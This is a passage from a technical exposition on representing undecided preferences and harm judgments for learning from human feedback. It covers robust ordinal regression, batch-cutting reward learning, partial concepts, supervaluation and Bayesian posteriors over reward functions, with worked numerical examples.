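The preference for a over b is necessary if d(a,b) ≥ 0 and possible if D(a,b) ≥ 0. The options have a finite number of scores, so the programme needs the height of each curve only at those scores. In the weight example, the minimum for (7,6) over (8,3) is 0.82, so the preference is necessary. For (6,4) over (5,5), the minimum is −0.25 and the maximum is 0.09, so this preference is possible but not necessary.

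Without any comparisons, a is necessarily at least as good as b only if a scores at least as high on every criterion. Each comparison that these scores don't already imply adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. A system should store both kinds, because undecided pairs look like ties in a ranking based on the possible preferences alone. Greco and colleagues define such a ranking, in which two options are indifferent if each is possibly at least as good as the other.

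Whether a preference is necessary depends on the class of functions allowed. If the designer of the weight example allows any additive curves, one function that fits both of the rater's comparisons gives 0 for helpfulness up to 7 and 0.4 from 8 upwards, and 0 for caution up to 6 and 0.6 from 7 upwards. It gives (8,3) a value of 0.4 and (7,6) a value of 0, so the preference for (7,6) over (8,3) is no longer necessary. The choice of class can also reverse a close ranking. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) ranks Italian regions and reports that Emilia-Romagna finished ahead of Trento with 56.5% probability under linear value functions, but Trento finished ahead with 63.6% probability when the functions could be nonlinear.

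Some applications keep many fitting weights and then reduce them to one. *PREF-XAI* (2026), which ranks explanations of a machine-learning model to suit a user's taste, samples 10,000 fitting weight vectors and can average them into a central one. It also tries the vector that satisfies the user's ranking by the widest margin. In the weight example, averaging gives w = 0.46 and the widest margin gives w = 0.47. Both put (5,5) above (6,4), even though 27% of the interval gives the opposite order.

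### When no utility fits

Suppose the rater also prefers (9,2) to (5,8), which requires w ≥ 0.6. No weight satisfies all three comparisons. Greco and colleagues list several possible reasons. The rater may have made a mistake, her preferences may be unstable or may not fit an additive model, or she may be using a criterion that the model lacks.

If the comparisons are inconsistent, the analyst can accept a limited total error in them or look for the smallest group whose removal makes the rest consistent. In the example, the analyst could remove either the new comparison or the preference for (4,7) over (9,1). The method presents such alternatives to the person, who can decide which of her statements to withdraw.

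The person can also state how confident she is in each comparison. A necessary preference then gets the confidence of the least certain comparison it depends on. The conclusion that (7,6) is better than (8,3) requires only w ≤ 0.75, which follows from her choice of (4,7) over (9,1), so doubts about her choice of (8,2) over (3,5) don't weaken it.

### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

The same approach can work when the utility is a neural network. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, teach simulated robots from comparisons between two recorded movements. Their reward networks have more than 130,000 adjustable numbers, so they can't describe the fitting set exactly. Their method instead repeats three steps:

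1. It finds 16 reward networks that fit the earlier answers, starting the search from different points.
2. It uses these networks to generate movements, and asks about ten pairs on which the networks disagree.
3. It cuts from the set the rewards that conflict with this batch of answers.

To measure disagreement, the method counts how many of the M networks prefer each movement:

$$\mathrm{DIS}=\frac{4\,n_+\,n_-}{M^2}$$

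The score is 0 if all the networks agree and 1 if they split evenly. In the main experiments, a pair needed a score above 0.75 to be used as a question, so with 16 networks at least five had to be in the minority. Either answer the person gives will rule out some of the networks.

A strict cut would remove the true reward after a single false label, as candidate elimination does. Working in batches allows some tolerance. Let V(θ) be the number of answers in a batch of N that reward θ reproduces, and let γ be the largest share of false answers that the designer expects in any batch. The method keeps θ if

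$$V(\theta)\ge\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, a reward survives if it matches at least eight. The true reward can't be lost as long as no batch contains more than two false answers, and the method doesn't need to know which answers are false.

This tolerance leaves more cases undecided. If the three inconsistent comparisons in the weight example form one batch, and the designer tolerates one false answer, the weights from 0.375 to 0.545 and from 0.6 to 1 remain. The set is no longer empty, but it contains weights above 0.75, so (7,6) is no longer necessarily better than (8,3).

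The limit also has to hold in every batch. If each answer is independently false with probability 0.2, about a third of batches of ten contain more than two false answers. The true reward has only about a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. In the experiments, a program flipped a fixed share of the labels in each batch, which avoids this problem.

For error-free answers, Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the number of questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward predicts all but a share ε of the person's comparisons correctly after

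$$K\le O\!\left(\zeta\Big(d\log\zeta+\log\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\Big)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

questions. Here ζ is the disagreement coefficient, and d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of comparisons to which the reward class can give every possible pattern of answers. Apart from a very slowly growing term, the number of questions rises with log(1/ε), so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles it. A learner that labels random pairs has a bound that grows at least a hundredfold.

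But d is likely to be huge for a neural network, so the formula doesn't give a realistic number of questions. The proof also assumes the questions are drawn at random from the disagreement region, but the actual method generates movements from 16 networks and may miss disagreements that none of them shows.

There is also a limit on how quickly any learner can shrink the set with its own questions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) measures progress in bits, where one bit halves the set. A learner can't expect to gain more than one bit per question because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the target can choose more informative comparisons. In the paper's simulations, a perfect teacher needed about half as many rounds, but it had to know exactly what the learner had already learned.

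Xie and colleagues compared their method with a conventional one that trains three networks under the Bradley–Terry model. A program with access to the true reward took the human's role. The table shows average performance over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Task | Using the true reward | Conventional, no false labels | Batch cutting, no false labels | Conventional, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
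|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

The method's advantage is large when many labels are false. However, the designers set γ to the true error rate and used more networks than the conventional method does, which might explain part of the difference. In a separate test on walking with 20% false labels, setting γ to 0.3 did little harm, while setting it to 0 reduced performance considerably. Overestimating γ somewhat therefore seems safer than assuming no errors, although it may require more questions.

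The robot uses the set to choose its questions, but it finally acts on the average of the surviving rewards, so its behaviour doesn't show which comparisons are still unresolved.

### Ignorance or a real gap

A comparison between (6,4) and (5,5) can be open for at least two reasons. Danan and colleagues note that people may be intrinsically unable to rank some options, or may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. If the rater is unable to rank the two options, only the whole set of utility functions describes her correctly. If she has a definite weight that nobody has measured, one utility function in the set is correct and more questions can find it.

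The distinction matters when she can't rank the two replies but picks (6,4) because a form requires a choice. The system then infers that w ≥ 0.5 and reports that she necessarily prefers (9,3) to (4,7), which requires w ≥ 0.444. That pair was open before, and she may have no such preference.

Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" avoids the false label, but the system also has to record that answer. Robust ordinal regression turns preferences and indifference into constraints on the set of utility functions. An unranked pair adds no constraint, so the set is the same whether the rater declined to rank the pair or was never asked. A designer could instead require the set to contain weights on both sides of 0.5. If a later comparison implied w ≤ 0.45, the system would then detect the conflict with her earlier answer.

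Hesitation alone doesn't prove a gap, because a rater with w = 0.49 would find the two replies almost equal. The small-improvement test can help, because that rater should readily choose (6.1, 4.1) over (5, 5), while a rater who can't weigh helpfulness against caution may still hesitate. But the test is not conclusive, because a rater who has a definite preference may also hesitate if she finds it hard to work out.

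McCarthy and colleagues distinguish incomplete tastes from incomplete beliefs. A rater may be unable to compare two replies about a stunt because she can't weigh the reader's freedom against the danger, or because she doesn't know how dangerous the stunt is. Information about injury rates helps only in the second case.

An open comparison can also arise when several people each have a definite preference but disagree. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the rankings shared by every member of a family of complete preferences. If one rater has w = 0.4 and another has w = 0.52, they agree on the original two comparisons but disagree about (6,4) and (5,5).

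A set of utility functions can accommodate the majority cycles that Dong and colleagues showed no single score can fit. If three raters rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB, two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A set with one utility function for each rater contains no contradiction, and it leaves all three pairs unranked because the raters disagree on each. Building this set requires labels that identify the raters, since pooled votes don't show which judgements came from the same person.

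### When the true utility needs a missing feature

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the true utility belongs to the chosen class. Suppose it doesn't, because the rater also subtracts 3 points from a reply when someone affected by it has refused consent. Her true weight is w = 0.7, and among the four replies in her original comparisons, only (9,1) receives this penalty.

Her true utility for (9,1) is 6.6 − 3 = 3.6, so she prefers (4,7), which is worth 4.9. She also prefers (8,2) to (3,5). These are the same answers as before, so the model's range for w is again 0.375 to 0.545. The true weight is outside this range even though every label is accurate.

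The model now produces a false necessary preference between (5,7) and (7,4), neither of which involves a problem with consent. Every weight in the interval ranks (5,7) higher, but the rater values it at 5.6 and (7,4) at 6.1. Because the surviving weights all rank the pair the same way, a system that asks the rater only about pairs they rank differently would never ask about this one.

If someone asks anyway, her answer requires w ≥ 0.6 and the set becomes empty. The empty set reveals a problem but not its cause. Removing the smallest inconsistent group would discard an accurate comparison, and batch cutting with a tolerance for errors could treat her answer as one of the expected false labels. The designer has to look at the replies to discover that consent was missing from (9,1).

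A missing feature can also create false indifference. If two replies score equally on helpfulness and caution but only one involves a lack of consent, every weighting of those two scores gives the replies the same value. The result is a tie instead of an open comparison.

Adding an unknown penalty v for missing consent brings the true utility back into the class. The preference for (4,7) over (9,1) now implies only 11w ≤ 6 + v, which allows weights up to 0.82 if v = 3 and every weight up to 1 if v ≥ 5. The order of (7,6) and (8,3), which the simpler model had settled, is undetermined again until further comparisons limit v.

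## Partial models with true, false and undecided cases

A set of fitting rules or utility functions can be too large to store, and people can't easily read it. A shorter record has a single entry for each case. A *partial concept* is a function that assigns each case in a set X one of three values:

$$c:X\to\{\text{yes},\ \text{no},\ \text{undecided}\}$$

Every candidate set has a partial concept, which labels a case "yes" if all the rules in the set classify it as harmful, "no" if they all classify it as harmless, and "undecided" if they disagree. In the harm example, the ladder gets "yes", the recipe "no", and the stunt and the post "undecided". A *completion* keeps every "yes" and "no" and replaces each "undecided" with one or the other. The partial concept in the example has four completions, which are the rules I, N, I-and-N and I-or-N.

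A partial concept holds much less information than the set of rules it summarises. Four cases allow 3⁴ = 81 partial concepts but 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of rules, which means many sets must share a summary. Seven sets share this one, including the set of all four rules and the set that contains only I and N. A system that stores only the partial concept can't recover which of the seven sets produced it.

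### Strong Kleene logic

A system may also have to judge compound statements, such as "both of these requests are harmless". *Strong Kleene logic*, which the logician Stephen Kleene devised, calculates the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, explains that Kleene thought of the third value as undefined and wanted his tables to be compatible with any increase in information. A definite verdict therefore stands however the undecided parts turn out later. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves undecided as it is. The other connectives work like this:

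| A | B | A and B | A or B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | undecided | undecided | true | undecided |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| undecided | true | undecided | true | true |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| undecided | false | false | undecided | undecided |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | undecided | false | undecided | true |
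| false | false | false | false | true |

"The ladder or the stunt is harmful" is true because the ladder alone is enough. But "the stunt is harmful or it is not" is undecided because both its parts are, even though it is true under all four rules. Every law of classical logic has the same problem, since a statement is undecided whenever all its parts are. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed calling these laws *quasi-tautologies* because they are never false. Rosanna Keefe, another philosopher, replied that the name adds nothing, since people are entitled to assert a statement because it is true, not because it is either true or undecided.

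### Supervaluation

*Supervaluation* avoids this result by evaluating each statement on whole completions, which philosophers usually call *precisifications*. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible completion, false if it is false on every one, and undecided otherwise. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, trace the idea to Henryk Mehlberg's early proposal that a vague word has many precise senses. Bas van Fraassen then built a formal theory on sets of classical interpretations to explain presupposition, and Kit Fine applied the same kind of model to vagueness in 1975.

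With all four rules admissible, the two methods compare as follows:

| Statement | Rules that make it true | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stunt is harmful | I, I-or-N | undecided | undecided |
| The stunt is harmful or it is not | all four | undecided | true |
| The stunt is harmful and it is not | none | undecided | false |
| The stunt or the post is harmful | I, N, I-or-N | undecided | undecided |

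*Subvaluation* is the dual of supervaluation. It counts a statement as true if at least one admissible completion makes it true, and as false if at least one makes it false, so a statement can be both. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, illustrate the difference with a nineteenth-century New York court case in which an inspector of fish oil wanted $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. If "fish" can mean either any sea creature (the everyday meaning) or only what zoologists call a fish, "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false under supervaluation and both true and false under subvaluation. The court had to decide whether the fee was owed, and it ruled for the inspector on the everyday meaning.

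Supervaluation corresponds to the necessary preferences of robust ordinal regression, and subvaluation to the possible ones.

### A link between two undecided cases

Suppose the designers now add a written rule that if the mocking post is harmful, so is the stunt. This eliminates N, which classifies the post as harmful and the stunt as harmless. The remaining candidates, I, I-and-N and I-or-N, still differ on both the post and the stunt, so every entry in the partial concept stays the same even though a quarter of the candidates are gone.

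Strong Kleene logic can't recover the lost information, because it evaluates the designers' conditional as "if undecided, then undecided", which is undecided. The boundaries of a version space don't record the conditional either. The most specific remaining rule is still I-and-N and the most general is still I-or-N. N lies between them, so a system that stores only the boundaries would readmit N. Supervaluation over the three remaining rules makes the conditional true, because each of them satisfies it.

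The link affects what the system can learn from the next label. If a rater labels the post harmful, only I-or-N remains, so the stunt is also harmful. A system with only the partial concept would change the entry for the post and leave the stunt undecided. It might then ask an unnecessary question, or a moderator might mark the stunt "harmless" and unknowingly bring back N.

Fine called such links *penumbral connections*, after the penumbra of borderline cases around a vague word. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez explain that logical laws and constraints on meaning still hold for borderline cases. Someone may be neither clearly short nor clearly tall, but nobody is both short and tall. Each precisification makes all the related words precise at the same time, so it can't give them incompatible meanings.

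When a concept has a vague threshold, deciding one borderline case often constrains how others can be decided. Suppose injuries are rated from 1 to 10 for severity, and everyone agrees that those rated up to 3 don't count as harm and those rated 8 or more do. Severities 4 to 7 are undecided, which gives 2⁴ = 16 completions. Only five of them have a single threshold. The other 11 are absurd because each counts some injury as harm but not a more severe one, such as severity 5 but not severity 6. The partial concept doesn't distinguish the five sensible completions from the 11 absurd ones.

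A system could store the partial concept with the written constraints. For example, "Undecided from 4 to 7, and a more severe injury always counts if a less severe one does" describes the five thresholds exactly. Such a description is often far shorter than a list of rules, but the system has to work out what the constraints imply whenever it evaluates a statement.

### What happens if the rules vote

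Supervaluation settles a case only when all the rules agree, so a single differing rule can leave it undecided. A majority vote would settle more cases. List and colleagues examine majority voting and other ways of combining verdicts. They treat each precisification as a *perspective*, which assigns true or false to every statement, and define an *aggregation function* as any method that combines the verdicts of several perspectives into one set.

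Suppose the designers drop the earlier link and instead state that at least one of the stunt and the post is harmful. That eliminates I-and-N and leaves three perspectives:

| | Stunt is harmful | Post is harmful | Both are harmful | At least one is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-or-N | true | true | true | true |
| I | true | false | false | true |
| N | false | true | false | true |
| Majority | true | true | false | true |
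| Supervaluation | undecided | undecided | undecided | true |
| Subvaluation | true and false | true and false | true and false | true |

Most of the rules classify the stunt as harmful, and most classify the post as harmful, but under most of them it is false that both are. The majority verdicts are therefore contradictory when taken together, even though each rule is consistent.

List and colleagues then state five conditions that an aggregation function might reasonably satisfy:

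- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for every combination of perspectives that are each classically consistent and complete.
- *Consequence-closed truth*: whatever follows logically from the accepted statements is also accepted.
- *Global unanimity preservation*: if the perspectives agree on every statement, the overall verdicts are the ones they agree on.
- *Sentence-wise independence*: the overall verdict on a statement depends only on the perspectives' verdicts on that same statement.
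- *Sensitivity*: every perspective can make a difference to the result in at least some situation.

They prove that supervaluation is the only aggregation function that satisfies all five. The proof uses *winning* groups of perspectives. A group is winning if a statement is true overall whenever all perspectives in the group accept it and all others reject it.

1. Because of independence, a list of the winning groups for each statement completely describes the function.
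2. Closure under consequence implies that the same groups win for every statement.
3. The group of all perspectives wins, the empty group doesn't, and a winning group still wins if more perspectives join it.
4. If two groups win, so does the group of perspectives that belong to both. Suppose one group accepts A and the other accepts B. Then A and B are both true overall, so "A and B" must be true as well, although only the shared members accept it.
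5. With finitely many perspectives, taking such overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest winning group. A statement is true overall exactly when everyone in that group accepts it.
6. A perspective outside the smallest group could never affect the result. Sensitivity forbids this, so the group contains every perspective, and a statement needs unanimous support.

Mathematicians call a collection of groups with the properties in steps 3 and 4 a *filter*. Majority voting violates step 4. I-or-N and I form a majority, and so do I-or-N and N, but these two majorities share only I-or-N, which has one vote out of three.

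Raising the required majority can prevent contradictions. Let k be the size of the largest set of statements that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one of them is removed. List and colleagues show that a quota above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the statements in the table, k is 3, so the quota must be above two-thirds. With ten rules, seven votes would be enough. But seven rules could classify the stunt as harmful and seven could classify the post as harmful, while only four classify both as harmful. The system would then accept that the stunt is harmful and that the post is harmful, but have no verdict on whether both are.

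The quota also rises quickly if the system has to handle every possible statement about the open cases. With m open cases, k is 2ᵐ. For ten cases the quota is above 1,023/1,024, which requires unanimity in any set of up to 1,024 rules.

Other methods give up independence and produce a complete set of verdicts. A *priority function* takes the statements in a fixed order and puts each one to a vote unless earlier results already imply the answer. In the example, the order alone decides which rule is selected. Voting on the stunt and the post first selects I-or-N. Voting first on "both are harmful" selects I if the stunt comes next and N if the post does.

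A *distance-based function* picks the set of verdicts that has the fewest total disagreements with the perspectives. If only the verdicts on the stunt and the post count, I-or-N wins with two disagreements, while I and N have three each. If "both are harmful" counts as a third statement, all three rules tie at four. These methods may be useful when a system must act, but they replace the candidate set with one rule, and which rule they pick depends on details that have little to do with harm.

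Majority voting does work when the perspectives can be arranged along a line so that, for every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority verdict then always matches that of the middle perspective. The five injury thresholds, from 4 to 8, form such a line for statements about single injuries, so the majority verdict is always that of the threshold of 6. I, N and I-or-N can't form such a line because each differs from both of the others on some statement, so each of the three would have to be at one of the line's two ends.

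The theorem's first condition doesn't fit a learner perfectly, since a learner has one candidate set and the constraints exclude many combinations. List and colleagues also prove a version for a single fixed set of perspectives. It replaces independence with *neutrality*, which requires the same overall verdict for any two statements that exactly the same perspectives support. In the example, I-or-N and N both support "the post is harmful". The statement "the ladder is harmful if the stunt is harmless or the post is harmful" can have other supporters, and when it does, neutrality doesn't require the two statements to get the same verdict. A designer who fears missed harms more than false alarms may still want to treat "harmful" and "harmless" differently when their support is the same. That fear is a good reason to act cautiously, but it isn't evidence that the harmful verdict is true.

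### Objections to supervaluation

The most common complaint about supervaluation is that it breaks *compositionality*, the principle that the truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts. When all four rules are admissible, "the stunt is harmful or it is not" is true and "the stunt or the post is harmful" is undecided, although both join two undecided parts with "or". After the designers exclude I-and-N, "the stunt or the post is harmful" becomes true, but neither "the stunt is harmful" nor "the post is harmful" is true. Dinis reports that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore did not dispute the mathematics but thought that such results violate basic principles about "or" and about truth.

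Replacing the three values with degrees doesn't restore compositionality. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) suggests reading a statement's degree of truth as the share of people who accept it, and points out that the degrees of two statements don't determine the degree of their conjunction. The same is true of shares of rules. Half of the four rules classify the stunt as harmful, half classify the post as harmful, and a quarter classify both as harmful. Half also classify the stunt as harmless, but none classify it as both harmful and harmless. Fuzzy logic usually gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' degrees, so it would assign one half to both conjunctions.

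This objection has limited force for a record of candidate rules, because any method that works from separate entries must treat the two "or" statements alike and so loses a difference that the rules contain. A more serious problem with supervaluation is the amount of computation it can take. With 50 undecided cases there are about 10¹⁵ completions, and checking a statement against the constraints can be slow. Strong Kleene logic needs only one pass through the statement, and whenever it gives a definite verdict, supervaluation gives the same one. A system could therefore try the Kleene tables first and search the completions only if the result is undecided.

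Under supervaluation, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every completion. A statement that isn't definitely true may be undecided rather than false. For example, the stunt is not definitely harmful, but a system that concluded it was harmless would be treating an undecided case as safe.

### Is there a hidden boundary?

Under each of the five injury thresholds, some severity counts as serious although the severity just below it doesn't. Supervaluation therefore makes it true that a sharp boundary exists, but no statement about where it lies is true. Dinis notes that this looks like a step back towards the *epistemic theory* of vagueness, defended by Timothy Williamson, which holds that a sharp boundary really exists but people can't know where it is.

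List and colleagues connect the epistemic theory to their theorem. If the overall verdicts must be classical, with every statement either true or false, no aggregation function satisfies the other four conditions. If sensitivity is dropped, only "dictatorships" remain, in which one fixed perspective determines every verdict. Williamson's theory has this structure because it holds that one precisification is correct, even if nobody can identify it. The result holds for finitely many perspectives, but other possibilities exist with infinitely many.

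Critics of the epistemic theory object that a word's meaning normally depends on how people use it, and nobody uses "heap" as if a single grain could matter. They also ask what could have put the boundary in one place instead of another.

Inconsistent labels don't settle whether a concept has a sharp boundary. Halpern gives an example about height that applies equally to injuries. Suppose injuries count as serious from exactly severity 5, a rater's estimates can be wrong by up to 1, and she reports "serious" only when she is sure. She then needs an estimate of at least 6, which she is certain to get only if the true severity is at least 7. Between 5 and 7 she may report "serious" on one day and not on another, even though the boundary is sharp. Halpern himself rejects an objective boundary, and holds that whether something is thin or sweet depends partly on the state of the person judging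 it. Both views predict inconsistent labels near the threshold.

Bennett and Gomez Alvarez set the dispute aside because it does not directly affect their formal analysis. A set of possible interpretations has much the same structure whether it represents ignorance or unsettled meaning.

### Which completions are admissible?

Supervaluation depends on a list of admissible completions, and that list can be vague too. If thresholds from 4 to 8 are admissible, it is hard to say why 3 is not. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*: the boundary between clear and borderline cases is also unclear. Dinis reports the criticism that supervaluationists say little about what makes a completion acceptable, except that it must respect penumbral connections.

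Repeating "definitely" doesn't express vagueness about which cases are definite, because on the usual definition whatever is definitely serious is also definitely definitely serious. Halpern instead combines "definitely" with what a person would report. An object can be definitely red for someone even if the facts about the object don't guarantee that she would report it as definitely red.

Because a verdict requires unanimity, the choice of completions matters a great deal. If someone admits the rule that nothing is harmful, even the ladder becomes undecided. In a candidate set, the ladder's label excludes that rule, so the feedback protects the verdict on the ladder, but it doesn't protect the verdicts on the stunt and the post in this way. Without the sensitivity condition, the theorem allows unanimity within any group of perspectives to determine every verdict, and a designer who declares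 some rules inadmissible is choosing such a group.

Keeping several named sets makes this choice visible. In the *standpoint logic* that Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use, a standpoint is a set of precisifications that fit one point of view, and □ₛφ means that φ is true on every precisification in standpoint s. Suppose a safety team accepts I and I-or-N while a legal team accepts N and I-and-N. The stunt is harmful from the safety team's standpoint and harmless from the legal team's, whereas the post is undecided within each team. A single partial concept marks both cases "undecided" and so does not record this difference.

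Some vagueness can't be recorded as verdicts on fixed cases. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe an arid region with a slightly moister valley running through it. Some people see one large desert and others see two, so the number of things to classify is unclear. Similarly, a post that mocks four relatives might be one harm or four. A partial concept has no entry for the number of harms, which matters if a system counts them.

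### Learning a partial concept

Learning theorists also study functions with three values, but they use the third value differently. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) use ⋆ to mean "undefined" and assume that the learner only sees cases where the true concept is defined. The third value then expresses an assumption about the data, for example that no case lies close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

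A class of concepts is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learner can get its error rate below any chosen ε, with any chosen probability 1 − δ, from a finite number of labelled cases. That number may depend on ε and δ but not on which concept is true or how often each case occurs. The VC dimension is defined as for reward functions, except that only definite verdicts count towards the patterns. Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, as for ordinary classes.

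Leaving cases undefined can make learning much easier. Take linear rules through the centre of a ball of radius R. A rule has a weight vector w of length 1, and a case x is harmful if w·x ≥ γ, harmless if w·x ≤ −γ, and undefined in between. Suppose these rules can produce every pattern of verdicts on n cases. Write yᵢ = 1 for "harmful" and −1 for "harmless". For each pattern, some w satisfies

$$n\gamma\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big\|$$

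If the signs yᵢ are random, the squared length on the right is at most nR² on average, so for some choice of signs the length is at most R√n. Hence nγ ≤ R√n, so n ≤ (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the VC dimension is at most 100, however many features there are. Without the gap, the VC dimension equals the number of features. *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (2026) extends such bounds, which don't depend on the number of features, to other shapes such as balls.

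Sometimes we can easily replace each partial concept with a completion and use ordinary learning theory. Alon and colleagues consider concepts that each classify half of all cases as harmless and leave the other half undefined. The rule "everything is harmless" completes all of these concepts and is never wrong on a defined case. A learner that has to output one of the original concepts does badly, because it must guess which half of the cases are defined, and an undefined output counts as an error.

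But a good completion doesn't always exist. Alon and colleagues construct a partial class that is easy to learn, with a VC dimension of 1, but every class of ordinary rules that completes it has an infinite VC dimension and so isn't learnable. Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes*, found a similar example for online learning, where cases arrive one at a time and the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. Their partial class is learnable online, but none of its extensions to ordinary concepts is learnable online or even in the PAC sense.

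Picking a rule that fits the labels, which is the standard recipe for ordinary classes, can therefore fail. Alon and colleagues use a variant of an older method, the *one-inclusion graph*, that never completes a concept. Its basic form works like this:

1. The learner takes m labelled cases and one new case, and lists every pattern of definite verdicts that the class allows on all m + 1.
2. It joins two patterns with a line if they differ on exactly one case.
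3. It gives each line a direction so that at most d lines lead away from any pattern, where d is the VC dimension. Such an arrangement always exists.
4. If the labels allow both verdicts on the new case, a line joins the two matching patterns, and the learner predicts the verdict to which the line points.

The true pattern has at most d lines leading away from it, so at most d of the m + 1 cases would be misclassified if each were treated in turn as the new one. The chance of an error on a random new case is therefore at most d/(m + 1). With d = 1 and m = 99 labels, it is at most 1%.

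The learner has to consult the labelled cases again for every prediction, and it doesn't produce a compact rule that a person could inspect. The guarantee covers only cases on which the true concept is defined. If users ask about the stunt, where the concept may be undefined, the learner may still give a definite verdict, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it if the concept is undefined there. A system that meets undecided cases needs a way to recognise them, which this theory doesn't provide.

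### Several correct answers

Some cases are open because more than one answer is right. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which each input has up to ℓ correct answers and a learner succeeds if it gives any of them. For example, a theorem can have many valid proofs. They compare three kinds of feedback. *Full-set feedback* reveals all the correct answers to an input, *bandit feedback* reveals whether the learner's proposed answer is correct, and a *demonstration* reveals one correct answer. Fine-tuning a language model on one good reply per prompt uses demonstrations.

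Demonstrations can be far less informative than full sets of acceptable replies. For example, the three possible replies might be a refusal, an answer with a warning, and a referral to an expert. Under most of the candidate rules, a refusal is always acceptable, and so is one of the other two replies, but which one varies arbitrarily with the prompt. Under one exceptional rule, refusals are never acceptable and the other two replies always are. A single full set shows whether refusals are acceptable. If they are, the learner can always refuse, and if not, it can always answer with a warning.

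Suppose the demonstrators never refuse. Their replies then look the same whether or not refusals are acceptable. However many demonstrations it sees, a learner that refuses is always wrong under the exceptional rule, and one that doesn't refuse has to predict an arbitrary choice between replies 2 and 3 for prompts it has never seen.

Hanneke and colleagues show that, when one of a class's rules is exactly right, the class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. An intersection accepts only the answers that all its rules accept and is undefined where they share none, so it can be a partial concept even when every original rule is complete. The number is ℓ + 1 because, if a collection of sets with at most ℓ answers each has no answer common to all of them, then some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets already have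 none in common. We can find them by taking one set and adding, for each of its answers, a set that lacks it.

Even when demonstrations are sufficient in principle, a learner may need many more demonstrations than full sets of correct answers. When the number of possible answers is finite, the number of full sets needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers per prompt. If ℓ is three, cutting the error rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many full sets but can take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations. Asking raters to mark every acceptable reply, or to check replies that the system proposes, can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The resulting record also distinguishes replies that raters rejected from replies that nobody demonstrated.

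## Posterior distributions and ensembles of reward models

A partial concept marks the stunt and the post as undecided but doesn't record which verdict is more plausible. Version spaces and sets of utility functions don't either, because they only mark each member as possible. A *posterior* adds this information because it is a probability distribution over generalisations, given the feedback.

### Bayes' rule over reward functions

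A designer starts with a *prior* p(r), which gives the plausibility of each reward function r before any feedback. The *likelihood* p(D | r) is the probability of the feedback D if r were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(r\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator p(D) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the weight example, the rater's two comparisons restricted w, the weight on helpfulness, to between 0.375 and 0.545, provided she made no mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes. If the utilities serve as its scores, the likelihood of her two answers is σ(8w − 3) · σ(6 − 11w). With a uniform prior on w from 0 to 1, the posterior peaks near w = 0.45, but only 37% of it lies within the original interval. The preference for (7,6) over (8,3), which every weight in that interval supported, now has a probability of 96%. For the comparison that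 the interval left open, the probability that (6,4) is better than (5,5) is 0.36.

A single false answer can no longer eliminate the true weight, but contradictions become harder to notice. The rater's third preference, for (9,2) over (5,8), emptied the set of weights, but a posterior never becomes empty. Even the best weight, about 0.585, gives the three answers a joint probability of only 0.15, hardly more than the 0.125 from coin tosses. For the first two answers alone, the best weight gives 0.48, compared with 0.25 from coin tosses. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, so a designer needs to check the likelihood too.

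Bayes' rule also can't raise a probability of zero. If the prior covers different values of w but no penalty for missing consent, the posterior will never include such a penalty, no matter how many answers depend on it.

### How the prior settles open cases

Dividing Bayes' rule for one reward by Bayes' rule for another removes p(D):

$$\frac{p(r_1\mid D)}{p(r_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid r_1)}{p(D\mid r_2)}\cdot\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}$$

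If both rewards make the feedback equally probable, the middle fraction is 1, and their relative plausibility stays where the prior put it.

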